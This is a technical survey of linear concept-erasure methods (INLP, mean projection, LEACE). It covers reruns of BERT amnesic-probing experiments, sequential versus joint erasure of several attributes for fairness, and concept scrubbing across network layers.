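The choice matters little when the correlation is weak. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. For the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons across concept groups. For the third with the weakest correlations, it did slightly worse, since it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction in loss was not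 statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

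## Part-of-speech removal in BERT, repeated with three methods

Amnesic probing erases a concept and measures how much worse the network performs. Its results depend heavily on the erasure method, because INLP can damage even a classifier that never used the concept. Two later studies repeated part of the original BERT experiments with mean projection or LEACE alongside INLP, and some of the conclusions changed.

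### The test and its two controls

Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on BERT's final-layer activations and passed the erased activations to the original output layer, which predicts a word. In their first experiments, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy was high before erasure, at 94%. When they masked the word, accuracy before erasure was 57%.

Three of the six properties studied matter here: grammatical dependency (41 labels), fine part of speech (45 tags, which separate, for example, past-tense from present-tense verbs), and coarse part of speech (12 tags, such as noun, verb and determiner).

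The first control deletes as many directions as INLP did, but chooses them at random. A property passes if random deletion lowers accuracy less than INLP does. Otherwise, the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT uses the property. The coarse tags passed clearly. With 264 directions deleted, accuracy was 61.9% after INLP and 89.7% after random deletion. For the fine tags, with 585 directions deleted, the figures were 12.3% and 56.5%, respectively. The dependency labels, with 738 directions deleted, passed only narrowly.

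In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching 32 extra numbers to each erased activation, using a different set for each value of the property, and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy rose to 97.3% with the coarse tags restored. It reached only 73.8% with the dependency labels restored, so INLP had destroyed other information too in that case. Retraining with the labels attached to intact activations added 3 to 4 points, so these scores should be compared with a baseline a little above the original 94%.

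### One layer at a time

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment at each layer of BERT, with 18 coarse tags and unmasked words. Each run erased the tags at a single layer and ran the later layers as usual.

Twenty rounds of INLP cut the rank of the activations by 360, almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part-of-speech tags better than the majority-class rate. LEACE cut the rank by 17, one less than the number of tags.

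INLP also did the most harm at layer 6 of 12, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Someone who relied on INLP would have concluded that part of speech matters most in the middle of the network, rather than near the end as the LEACE results suggest.

The random control in this rerun deleted only 18 directions, which is the right number for LEACE but far too few for INLP. Elazar and colleagues deleted as many random directions as INLP did at each layer, then subtracted the harm this caused. On unmasked words, their largest effect was also at layer 11, where INLP did 41 points more harm than the control. The comparison is loose because the tag sets differ, but it suggests that much of the apparent peak at layer 6 was harm that deleting any equally large set of directions would cause.

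### Three erasers on the final layer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned to the final layer and ran the whole procedure, with both controls, for all three erasers. They covered the dependency labels and the two sets of tags, but could not obtain the data for the other three properties.

INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels (19 rounds of 41), 765 for fine part-of-speech tags and 240 for coarse tags. Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per label, or 41, 45 and 12 respectively. The table gives word-prediction accuracy on unmasked words, with each eraser followed by its own random control.

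| Removed | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Equally many random directions | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Equally many random directions | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Equally many random directions | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

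Deleting random directions did more harm than INLP on dependency labels and fine tags. The fall from 94% to 9% is therefore not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. It isn't evidence that BERT ignores them either, because the general damage could hide a real effect. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control on all three properties, since deleting 41 or 45 random directions caused a drop of less than half a point.

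INLP did pass the comparison with random directions on the coarse tags, by 17 points. Its 240 directions therefore matter more to BERT than random ones do, but this doesn't show that the tags account for the whole 21-point drop. LEACE removes all the linear information about the tags, at least on the data used to fit it, and it caused a drop of only 3.9 points. Most of INLP's extra damage probably came from other information that its directions carried.

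The choice of eraser also changes which property appears to matter more. With INLP, accuracy was lower after removing dependency labels than after removing fine tags, both here and in the original study. With LEACE, removing fine tags lowers accuracy more, by 23 points compared with 7 for dependency labels. The LEACE comparison is more believable because LEACE deletes almost the same number of directions for each property (45 and 41).

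### Why the random control collapsed

A 768-dimensional space has only 768 independent directions. Deleting 779 random ones therefore deletes everything, and the output layer receives the same vector for every word. It then makes the same prediction each time, which was correct for 4.67% of words. The same figure appears once in the original study, for dependency labels on masked words, where INLP and its control each deleted 820 directions and accuracy fell to 4.67% with both. No eraser could be expected to reduce accuracy further than a control like this, however much BERT relied on the concept.

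INLP removed 779 directions, but they overlapped, so the rank of the test activations fell by only 629. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so the control removed more dimensions than INLP, which it was meant to match. The 738 random directions in Elazar and colleagues' own control left 12.3% accuracy, whereas INLP in the rerun removed fewer dimensions and left only 8.7%. If the control had been matched by rank, INLP would probably have passed for dependency labels.

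The rank counts are rough. For coarse tags, the count rose by 17 after mean projection, although a projection can't raise the rank. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. Another likely cause is that software ignores directions that are tiny compared with the largest one when it counts rank. If mean projection removes a very large direction, some of the small ones start to count.

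The fine-tag result depends heavily on when INLP stops. The original study stopped after 13 rounds and the rerun after 17. INLP's accuracy was similar in both, at 12.3% and 14.6%, but the control fell from 56.5% to 4.9%, so four more rounds turned a clear pass into a failure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference in rounds to random factors such as INLP's starting weights. They count the dependency and coarse-tag results as reproduced in substance, but not the fine-tag result. Their figures come from a single run, although they checked a few settings for stability.

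Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, avoids this problem by comparing INLP with random deletion at a fixed number of directions. The test used small networks, 128 numbers wide, that track how deeply brackets are nested. After 100 directions were deleted, a transformer lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy with INLP and 59% with random deletion. After 32 directions, the losses were 83% and 4%. Deleting fewer directions shows the difference between the two methods far more clearly, even though it leaves more of the concept in place.

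### Why mean projection costs more than LEACE

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection and LEACE as highly comparable, and recommend trying mean projection first because it needs less computation. That seems right for deciding whether BERT uses a property, but the methods give very different estimates of how much BERT uses it. Removing dependency labels caused a drop of 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE.

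Both methods have the same kernel when fitted on the same data, so the extra 7.3 points must come from how mean projection distorts the remaining information passed to the fixed output layer. An experimenter who used only mean projection would find dependency labels roughly twice as important as they appear with the other method.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of BERT's outputs gives the same ranking. The values for the random controls are in brackets.

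| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 7.97 (8.98) | 6.08 (8.90) | 1.99 (0.47) |
| Mean projection | 0.89 (0.28) | 1.63 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.00) |
| LEACE | 0.34 (0.02) | 1.06 (0.02) | 0.19 (0.00) |

On coarse tags, removing the 12 directions found by mean projection changed the output about as much as removing 240 random ones (0.49 against 0.47), so the effect is specific to those directions. However, a single random draw is evidently a noisy baseline. For dependency labels, the controls for mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 random directions, yet one gave a divergence of 0.28 and the other 0.02.

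### New probes and restored labels

New probes hardly distinguish the three erasers. The next table gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained after each erasure.

| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.77% | 90.04% | 92.44% |
| INLP | 9.73% | 10.79% | 33.91% |
| Mean projection | 14.33% | 16.66% | 24.06% |
| LEACE | 14.33% | 16.28% | 25.87% |
| Majority-class rate | 11.44% | 13.22% | 31.76% |

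No score is more than 3.5 points above the majority rate. INLP has the lowest score on two properties and the highest on the third. Several scores are below the majority rate, so differences of a few points mean little. An audit that measured only residual information would rate the erasers about equal, even though INLP left BERT almost unable to predict a word.

INLP's results differ from those of the other methods in the test with restored labels, at least on the two properties where INLP deleted the most. These are the word-prediction accuracies after Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels and retrained the output layer.

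| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| Mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

After mean projection or LEACE, adding the labels brought accuracy to nearly 97% every time. After INLP, accuracy was still almost ten points short for dependency labels and more than four points short for fine tags. This is the best evidence in the study that INLP destroyed other information, and it doesn't depend on the faulty random control. On coarse tags, INLP came within 0.3 points of the other two methods.

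However, this test cannot detect distortion, because it retrains the output layer. Mean projection and LEACE differ by 7 points on dependency labels before retraining and by 0.2 points after. A full recovery therefore shows that the erased activations plus the label still contain what BERT needs, but not how much of the original drop came from losing the label.

### Masked words and single word classes

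The pattern was much the same when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the words from BERT. Accuracy started at 57.0%. LEACE lowered it to 48.2% when removing dependency labels, 37.6% for fine tags and 50.4% for coarse tags. Mean projection lowered it to 44.6%, 34.2% and 48.6%, respectively. The random controls for both methods stayed within half a point of the starting accuracy. INLP again lowered accuracy less than its random control did for dependency labels and fine tags, but it lowered accuracy more for coarse tags, to 33.3% compared with 54.3% for the control.

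LEACE's poor probe result on masked words, 25.7% accuracy on dependency labels after erasure, is probably a misprint. The scores listed before erasure in the same LEACE runs are 83.9% for dependency labels and 72.4% for coarse tags, roughly the reverse of the scores in the other runs. If the dependency-label and coarse-tag columns are swapped, LEACE closely matches mean projection.

The drop in accuracy also varied widely between kinds of words. With masked words, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing the coarse tags with INLP lowered accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Random deletion left accuracy on determiners at 83.5%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". A plausible reason is that English has few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing a missing word's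 part of speech nearly identifies the word in those cases, but leaves thousands of candidates if it is a noun.

The newer erasers limit the damage to such words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that accuracy on determiners fell by 79 points after INLP and by 68 after either of the other two methods. Accuracy on verbs fell by 10 points after INLP, and accuracy on particles (such as the "to" in "to go") fell by 44, but neither fell after the other methods. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only a few hundred words, including perhaps 34 determiners and 9 particles, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

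### What an equal number of directions leaves uncontrolled

A random control that deletes the right number of dimensions may still remove much less of each activation. A random set of k directions in d dimensions carries about k/d of an activation's squared length, or 5% for 41 directions in BERT. The directions that mean projection removes carry more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after erasure, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. For an orthogonal projection, the square of this number is the share of squared length that remains. The cosine was 0.83 after mean projection for dependency labels, so about 31% of the squared length was gone. It was 0.97 after deleting 41 random directions, so about 6% was gone.

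Mean projection may therefore pass the control partly because it removes six times as much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own random control, which cannot distinguish the effect of one particular subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily. The objection applies less to LEACE, because its cosine for dependency labels was 0.92 and its effect was still well above the control's.

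A better control would match the variance removed as well as the number of directions. Jiang did this for single directions, choosing random ones whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting them never removed more than 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so where deleting a probe's direction greatly reduced accuracy, the amount of variance removed was not the reason. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran no such control, so some of the effect of mean projection in BERT could come from the amount of variance it removes.

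Conversely, a small drop in task accuracy does not show that a network doesn't use a concept. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested this on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using examples built so that the answer depends on only two properties. In one version of RoBERTa, INLP lowered a probe's accuracy on each property by at least 40 points, but the model's task accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Erasing the correct answer itself lowered the probe's accuracy from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model still got 78.2% of the examples right, compared with 79.8% before.

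The model had some access to the answer, so the erasure must have missed a form of it that the model could use. The paper suggests that INLP removes too little when a concept has only two or three values, because the activations hold the same information many times over. This weakens the original finding that BERT's final layer doesn't depend on phrase boundaries, because that finding also rests on two-valued properties whose removal barely changed accuracy.

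Canby and colleagues raise a more basic objection to erasure. Every English sentence has a subject that is either singular or plural, so an activation with grammatical number erased may be unlike anything the network normally processes. They compared INLP with AlterRep, a method that uses the same probe directions but pushes each activation to the opposite value, singular to plural or the reverse. In BERT's final layer, at each method's best setting, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.72. AlterRep also had a much stronger and more consistent effect on whether BERT chose the right verb form. These results favour swapping a value over erasing it when the aim is to explain an existing network, but the comparison did not include mean projection or LEACE.

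## Removing two concepts one after the other

To remove both gender and race from activations, researchers can erase one and then the other. Later linear erasures cannot bring back linear information about the first concept. But the second concept can survive if researchers fitted its eraser before the first erasure.

### Why the first concept stays removed

Suppose concept A is linearly guarded, so the activation x has zero covariance with A's labels z. The covariance rule that *LEACE* uses for erasers holds for any later affine map Mx + c:

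Cov(Mx + c, z) = M Cov(x, z) = 0

Concept A therefore stays guarded, which we can also show with linear probes. A linear probe on Mx + c computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, so it is also a linear probe on x. If no linear probe could predict A from x, none can predict A from Mx + c.

The result covers any number of later mean projections, INLP rounds or LEACE erasures, but not nonlinear maps. A network's later layers can therefore make the concept linearly readable again.

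### Erasers fitted on the original activations

Suppose the difference between the class means is a = (1, 0) for concept A and b = (0.5, 0.87) for concept B. Both vectors have length one, and they are 60 degrees apart. An experimenter fits a mean projection for each concept on the original activations, then applies the projection for A followed by the one for B.

The first projection deletes the component along a, so the difference for B becomes (0, 0.87). Its component along the original b is 0.75, and the second projection subtracts that much of b:

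(0, 0.87) − 0.75 b = (−0.375, 0.217)

This vector has length 0.43, so 43% of B's difference survives. If the angle between a and b is θ, the surviving share is cos θ × sin θ. It is zero when a and b are at right angles and peaks at one half when they are 45 degrees apart.

The 43% understates the leak, because a new probe can undo the shrinkage. The second projection sends only multiples of b to zero. Every activation is at right angles to a after the first projection, but no nonzero multiple of b is at right angles to a, so the second projection sends nothing new to zero. The two projections together therefore remove one dimension, just as the first does alone. A new linear classifier without a penalty on large weights does exactly as well as if the second erasure had never happened, by the reasoning that Holstege and colleagues applied to projections with the same kernel.

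For example, suppose the two labels are independent, both differences are three times as long, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. After the first erasure, the means for B are 2.6 apart, and the best linear probe is 90% accurate. The second erasure halves this gap to 1.3, but it also halves the noise along the same line, so a probe with weights twice as long is still 90% accurate. At 89 degrees, the weights would have to be 57 times as long. A penalty on large weights would probably prevent this, so a regularised probe can make the second erasure look more successful than it is.

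The mean differences can be at an angle such as 60 degrees even if the network stores the two concepts at right angles, because correlated labels tilt the mean differences towards each other. Suppose the network stores A and B equally strongly along perpendicular directions u and v, and each label splits the data in half. If the labels agree for 63% of people, their correlation ρ is 0.27. The mean differences then point along u + ρv and v + ρu, and the cosine of the angle between them is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²) = 0.5.

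Subtracting both components at once, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender, avoids choosing an order but does not solve the problem. When a and b are 60 degrees apart, it turns a into −0.5b and b into −0.5a. Each difference keeps half its length, and the map is invertible, so no linear information is lost.

| Procedure at 60 degrees | Difference left for A | Difference left for B | Dimensions lost |
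|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a only | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Delete a, then the original b | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Subtract both components at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Delete a, refit, delete what is left of b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Refitting after the first erasure

The last row of the table shows the remedy, which is to measure B's mean difference again after deleting a. The new difference is (0, 0.87), and deleting that direction instead of the original b leaves no mean difference for either concept.

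As in INLP, the refitted direction is perpendicular to the first, so the two projections together delete the plane that contains a and b. Either order deletes the same plane, and a joint mean projection gives the same result in one step. Because the two deleted directions are perpendicular, the mean squared changes from the two steps add up exactly to the total mean squared change.

Refitting takes little work because the new difference is the original b after the first projection, which the experimenter can compute from the stored class means.

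*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses joint erasure to explain image classifiers, searching for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, one such set was "bay" and "countryside", so removing either concept alone was not enough to change the prediction. One of the paper's erasers searches for the embedding most similar to the original among those orthogonal to every erased concept's vector. Because this erases the concepts together, the result does not depend on their order, which suits explanations that are unordered sets.

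### Why refitted LEACE equals joint LEACE

LEACE moves activations obliquely, so the argument about perpendicular directions does not apply directly. But LEACE can be written as two least-squares regressions, and these give a proof. Assume that all activations and labels have had their means subtracted. The first regression predicts the labels from the activations:

ẑ = Σzx Σ⁻¹ x

Here Σzx is the transpose of Σxz. The second regression predicts the activations from ẑ, and LEACE subtracts that prediction:

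r(x) = x − Σxz (Σzx Σ⁻¹ Σxz)⁻¹ ẑ

Writing out the projection Q in the LEACE formula gives the same expression, with a pseudoinverse where necessary. LEACE therefore keeps the part of the activation that the predicted labels do not explain.

The proof uses the fact that the residual of a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with the predictors, and subtracting any other linear combination of the predictors would leave some correlation. Let ẑ_A and ẑ_B be the labels of A and B predicted from the original activations.

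1. Erasing A leaves x′, the remainder of x after a regression on ẑ_A. It is uncorrelated with ẑ_A.
2. Let e be the remainder of ẑ_B after a regression on ẑ_A. Since ẑ_B is a linear function of x, e is the same linear function of x′.
3. The best linear prediction of B's labels from x′ is e. To check this, split its error into (z_B − ẑ_B) + (ẑ_B − e). The first part is uncorrelated with x, and so with x′. The second part is a linear function of ẑ_A, which is uncorrelated with x′ by step 1.
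4. Refitted LEACE therefore regresses x′ on e and subtracts the prediction, which leaves x″. This is x minus a linear combination of ẑ_A and e, and it is uncorrelated with both, so it is the remainder of x after a regression on the two together.

Any linear combination of ẑ_A and e is also a linear combination of ẑ_A and ẑ_B. So x″ is the remainder after regressing x on both predicted labels, which is what LEACE gives for the two concepts jointly. This description is symmetric in A and B, so the order of removal does not matter. The combined eraser also makes the smallest mean squared change to x of any affine eraser that guards both concepts.

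If the experimenter does not refit, two LEACE erasures remove both concepts only when ẑ_A and ẑ_B are uncorrelated. That correlation also determines interference, Pont and Garth's measure of how much of one concept LEACE removes when it erases another. If each concept is a single number and the loss is squared error, step 3 implies that interference is the square of this correlation, so it is the same whichever concept is erased. Interference does harm when it affects a task, but not when both concepts have to be removed.

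The equivalence assumes that both erasers use the same covariance matrix. If one data set has gender labels and another has race labels, refitted LEACE can give slightly different results depending on which concept is erased first. The order doesn't affect mean projection, because its result depends only on the two mean differences. Sampling error affects both methods, as it does with a single concept.

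### What comes back along the first direction

When the experimenter does not refit, deleting b can restore a component along a, which in the example is −0.375 for B's difference. For any activation, with x′ its value after the first projection,

component along a after deleting b = −(a · b)(b · x′)

This does not restore linear information about A. The new component depends only on x′, in which A is already guarded, so on average it is the same for both values of A. It carries information about B and anything else that varies along b. An old probe for A that reads the direction a would produce varying scores again, but those scores would now reflect race, for example, rather than gender.

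The new component is harmless if the concern is leaks of concept A. It can matter when a fixed network reads the direction a and the aim is to keep that component at zero, as when researchers ablate two refusal directions in a chat model.

Deleting a again removes the component along a but puts a smaller one back along b. Within the plane of a and b, each further projection multiplies what remains of an activation by cos θ. At 60 degrees the factor is one half, so less than a thousandth remains after ten more projections. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.985, and the remainder takes 301 projections to fall below 1%. The sequence converges on the joint projection, which has no component along either direction. John von Neumann proved that alternating projections converge in this way for subspaces in general.

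Unless a and b are perpendicular, any finite number of alternations removes only one dimension, so in exact arithmetic an unregularised probe could still recover B. Refitting reaches the limit of these alternations in two steps.

### Combinations of attributes

Guarding two concepts separately does not guard their combination. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 1 for white women and black men, and −1 for white men and black women, with all four groups equally large. The entry averages zero for women, men, white people and black people, so gender and race are both guarded. Yet it still helps predict which of the two pairs a person belongs to.

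The remedy is to treat the four groups as one concept with four values. Erasing it takes up to three directions instead of two. With m two-valued attributes, this approach takes up to 2ᵐ − 1 directions instead of m, so four attributes need up to 15 instead of four.

*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) found such a leak in practice. The task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, while hiding the author's age and gender. After adversarial training, a probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only 2.2 points above the majority baseline for age and 1.6 for gender, but 9.1 for the two combined. The paper's own nonlinear method brought all three to within 0.7 points of the baseline. Removing both attributes lowered the task's F1 score by 1.6 or 2.2 points, depending on the version, compared with 1.0 for removing only gender and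 0.7 for only age. Those losses are close to additive, although the paper gives no error bars.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, extended INLP to several attributes. They trained a hate-speech classifier on tweets labelled with the writer's gender, age, race and location. Combining values of one or more of these attributes gives 80 overlapping groups, such as women, or young women in the United States. When they trained a probe for every group and deleted all 80 directions in each round, performance collapsed after four rounds.

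Most of those deletions were unnecessary for linear guardedness. Each of the 80 groups is made up of some of the 16 combinations of all four attributes, so deleting at most 15 directions would equalise the means of the 16 combinations and guard every group. Subramanian and colleagues' remedy was to delete only the main direction shared by the probes in each round. The table shows their results when they allowed performance on development data to fall by up to 10%. A group's gap is the difference between its true positive rate and the overall rate.

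| INLP's probes predict | F1 | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| Each attribute separately | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 |
| The 16 full combinations | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 |
| All 80 groups | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 |

Including the combinations reduced the average gap without reducing performance further. The result was weaker on biographies of nurses and surgeons, where the attributes were gender and the wealth of the person's country. Probes for all the groups reduced the largest gap to 0.224, compared with 0.291 for probes for the separate attributes, but the average gaps were nearly equal and F1 was lower, at 0.904 compared with 0.949.

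### Experiments on order

Few experiments measure the effect of erasing several attributes one after another. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) found relatively little work even on the broader problem of reducing bias for combinations of attributes. None of the experiments described here compares refitted LEACE with joint LEACE.

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) ran the closest test, in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, using word vectors trained on Reddit posts. They removed gender, race and religion with hard debiasing, an older method that deletes the main directions along which words in sets such as "he" and "she" differ. They measured bias by the average cosine distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes, where a higher score means less bias.

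| Concept | No erasure | Erased alone | Erased second | Erased jointly with one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 after race or religion | 0.695 with race, 0.790 with religion |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.892 after gender, 0.889 after religion | 0.924 with gender, 0.940 with religion |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 after gender or race | 0.941 with gender, 0.940 with race |

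Erasing a concept second was much less effective than erasing it alone, and for race it had no effect. Erasing two concepts jointly avoided this loss. Jointly erasing all three worked less well for race, with a score of 0.880, though that result was not statistically significant. Changes on three language tasks, including labelling parts of speech, were small and not significant for both sequential and joint erasure.

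Something about running hard debiasing twice seems more likely to be the main cause than overlap between the concepts' directions. Different pairs of concepts should overlap by different amounts, but the score for the second concept was almost the same whichever concept came first. Hard debiasing rescales vectors to length one and treats some words differently from others, so it is not a single affine map, and the results for LEACE and mean projection do not apply to it.

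Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, tried every order of the three concepts on the same kind of vectors. The concept removed first scored best. Religion scored 0.937 when removed first and 0.868 when removed after race, while race scored 0.929 when removed first and 0.888 when removed after religion. Sequential erasure lowered F1 for recognising names by 0.01, from 0.96. It did little to reduce bias in a toxic-comment classifier, where the measure for gender fell from 1.27 to 1.23 but those for race and religion rose slightly.

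When researchers retrain a model instead of projecting its activations, the first attribute they treat can end up with the worst result. *HateDebias* (2024) trained a hate-speech classifier to reduce bias on four attributes in turn and tested all 24 orders. Average bias was 0.0274 for the order age, gender, country, ethnicity, but 0.0635 for country, gender, ethnicity, age. Models that began with country kept the most bias, which the paper attributes to forgetting during the later steps. This kind of forgetting cannot happen with affine erasers. Order does not always matter much in other kinds of editing, though. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) edited an image generator's weights to remove 100 celebrities one at a time, and five random orders gave similar results.

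In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tested refitted linear erasers, but for one attribute across several languages. Each step computes the covariance between activations and labels for a subset of the languages, applies the earlier projections to it, and deletes the directions that remain. They expected order to matter because matrix products generally depend on order, but starting with all languages together or with each language separately gave similar results. This is mathematically expected if every step deletes all the directions in its covariance, because the steps then remove the same subspace in any order.

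Their experiments also measure how much the extra erasures lower task accuracy. On posts from Portuguese Stack Overflow, they erased the author's reputation from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then predicted whether a post was helpful. Upvotes help determine both reputation and helpfulness, so the two are strongly correlated. An eraser fitted only on Portuguese lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 64.4%, and the full sequence of erasers lowered it to 64.3%. The additional erasers therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and almost all the loss came from erasing an attribute correlated with the task.

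## Removing a concept at every layer of a language model

After LEACE or mean projection erases a concept at one layer, a linear probe can often recover it a layer or two later. A later linear eraser cannot bring back a linearly guarded concept, but the network's nonlinear layers can. To prevent this, researchers have to erase the concept at every layer, and each eraser then works on activations that the earlier ones have changed.

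### How the next layer restores a concept

Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose an eraser has given two classes the same mean, zero, along some direction, and the values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The positive values then average about 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second. ReLU turns the negative half of each class into zeros, so the class means become about 0.40 and 0.80. Because the means now differ, a linear probe can distinguish the classes again.

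The best cut-off on the output of one ReLU classifies only 58% of cases correctly, but a layer contains many ReLUs. If one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), their sum is the absolute value of x, and a cut-off on that sum classifies 66% correctly. If 100 independent directions differ in spread like this, a cut-off on the sum of their absolute values classifies more than 99.9% correctly. Most recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which have a similar effect.

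Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model, to erase the background from activations for pictures of birds. A new linear probe at that layer fell to an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98, because activations for the two kinds of background still differed in how they spread around their means. The performance of linear probes recovered within two layers. The network was still training with the eraser in place, which may have strengthened the recovery.

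Attention can also restore an erased concept, because it gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. If researchers erase grammatical number only at the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are", the next layer can copy it from "keys". Erasing the concept at every token of one layer prevents this, but only if the eraser removes it from each token separately, not just from their average. For example, if a concept adds 1 to one token and subtracts 1 from another, the plain average of the two contains no trace of it, but an attention head that weights them 0.75 and 0.25 recovers half of the signal.

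This may help explain a result from Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They used a frozen 12-layer model to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a measure of distance. After the first layer, they applied LEACE to remove information about how spread out a galaxy looks. Before erasure, a linear probe on the activations averaged over tokens explained 90.3% of the variance in this property, and afterwards it explained none. One attention step later, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the untouched model.

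The erasure still reduced the variance in redshift that a probe could explain at the end of the network, from 91.8% to 86.5%. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels reduced it by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the restored information did not fully replace what they had erased. The eraser may also have removed something else that helps to predict redshift.

### Self-repair after ablation

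Researchers had already seen networks compensate for the removal of whole components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters completing 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the score lowered it less.

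In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, removing a layer that had contributed 2 points would lower the total by only 0.6. An experimenter who looked only at the final output would underestimate the layer's contribution.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss. The paper attributes possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so normalisation enlarges everything that is left.

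Deleting a direction can also amplify any residue of the concept when the activation is next normalised. If an activation has length 10 and a component of 6 along the deleted direction, the remainder has length 8. Normalisation then makes every remaining component 25% larger than it would have been without the deletion.

These studies removed components rather than concepts, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the effect extends to features. A concept can also return without repair if later layers already computed it from other inputs. In the astronomy model, the attention head that best predicted a galaxy's spread explained 76.7% of the variance, but the other 11 heads in its layer together explained 77.1%. Setting that head's output to zero barely changed the redshift estimates.

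*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) tried to tell the two explanations apart by erasing a term that measures interference in merged models. When erased at layer 14, the term grew back to 94% of its original size by the output. When erased at layer 20, it grew back to 84%. A control experiment found no tendency for activations to return along this particular direction after a disturbance. The paper therefore concludes that later layers keep recomputing the term from inputs the erasure did not change, and it recommends erasing late. However, if a concept is erased late, all the earlier layers can still use it.

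### Concept scrubbing

*LEACE* proposes erasing the concept at every layer, in order, and calls the procedure concept scrubbing:

1. Run labelled text into the first layer and fit a LEACE eraser on the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser to those activations.
3. Pass the erased activations through the layer to get the input to the next one.
4. Fit a new eraser on that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

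Erasers fitted all at once on the unmodified network can fail to remove the concept at later layers, because each eraser changes the activations that later layers receive.

For example, suppose the first layer's activations have two entries. The first entry averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The second averages zero in both, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The next layer leaves the first entry unchanged and applies ReLU to the second. In the unmodified network, the next layer's class means differ by (2, 0.40). If an eraser at the first layer removes the difference in the first entry, they still differ by (0, 0.40).

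Mean projection fitted on the unmodified network removes the direction (2, 0.40), which leaves 98% of the new difference. LEACE fitted on the same network also fails to remove the difference, because it maps only multiples of (2, 0.40) to zero. An eraser fitted after the first erasure removes the direction (0, 0.40), and no difference remains.

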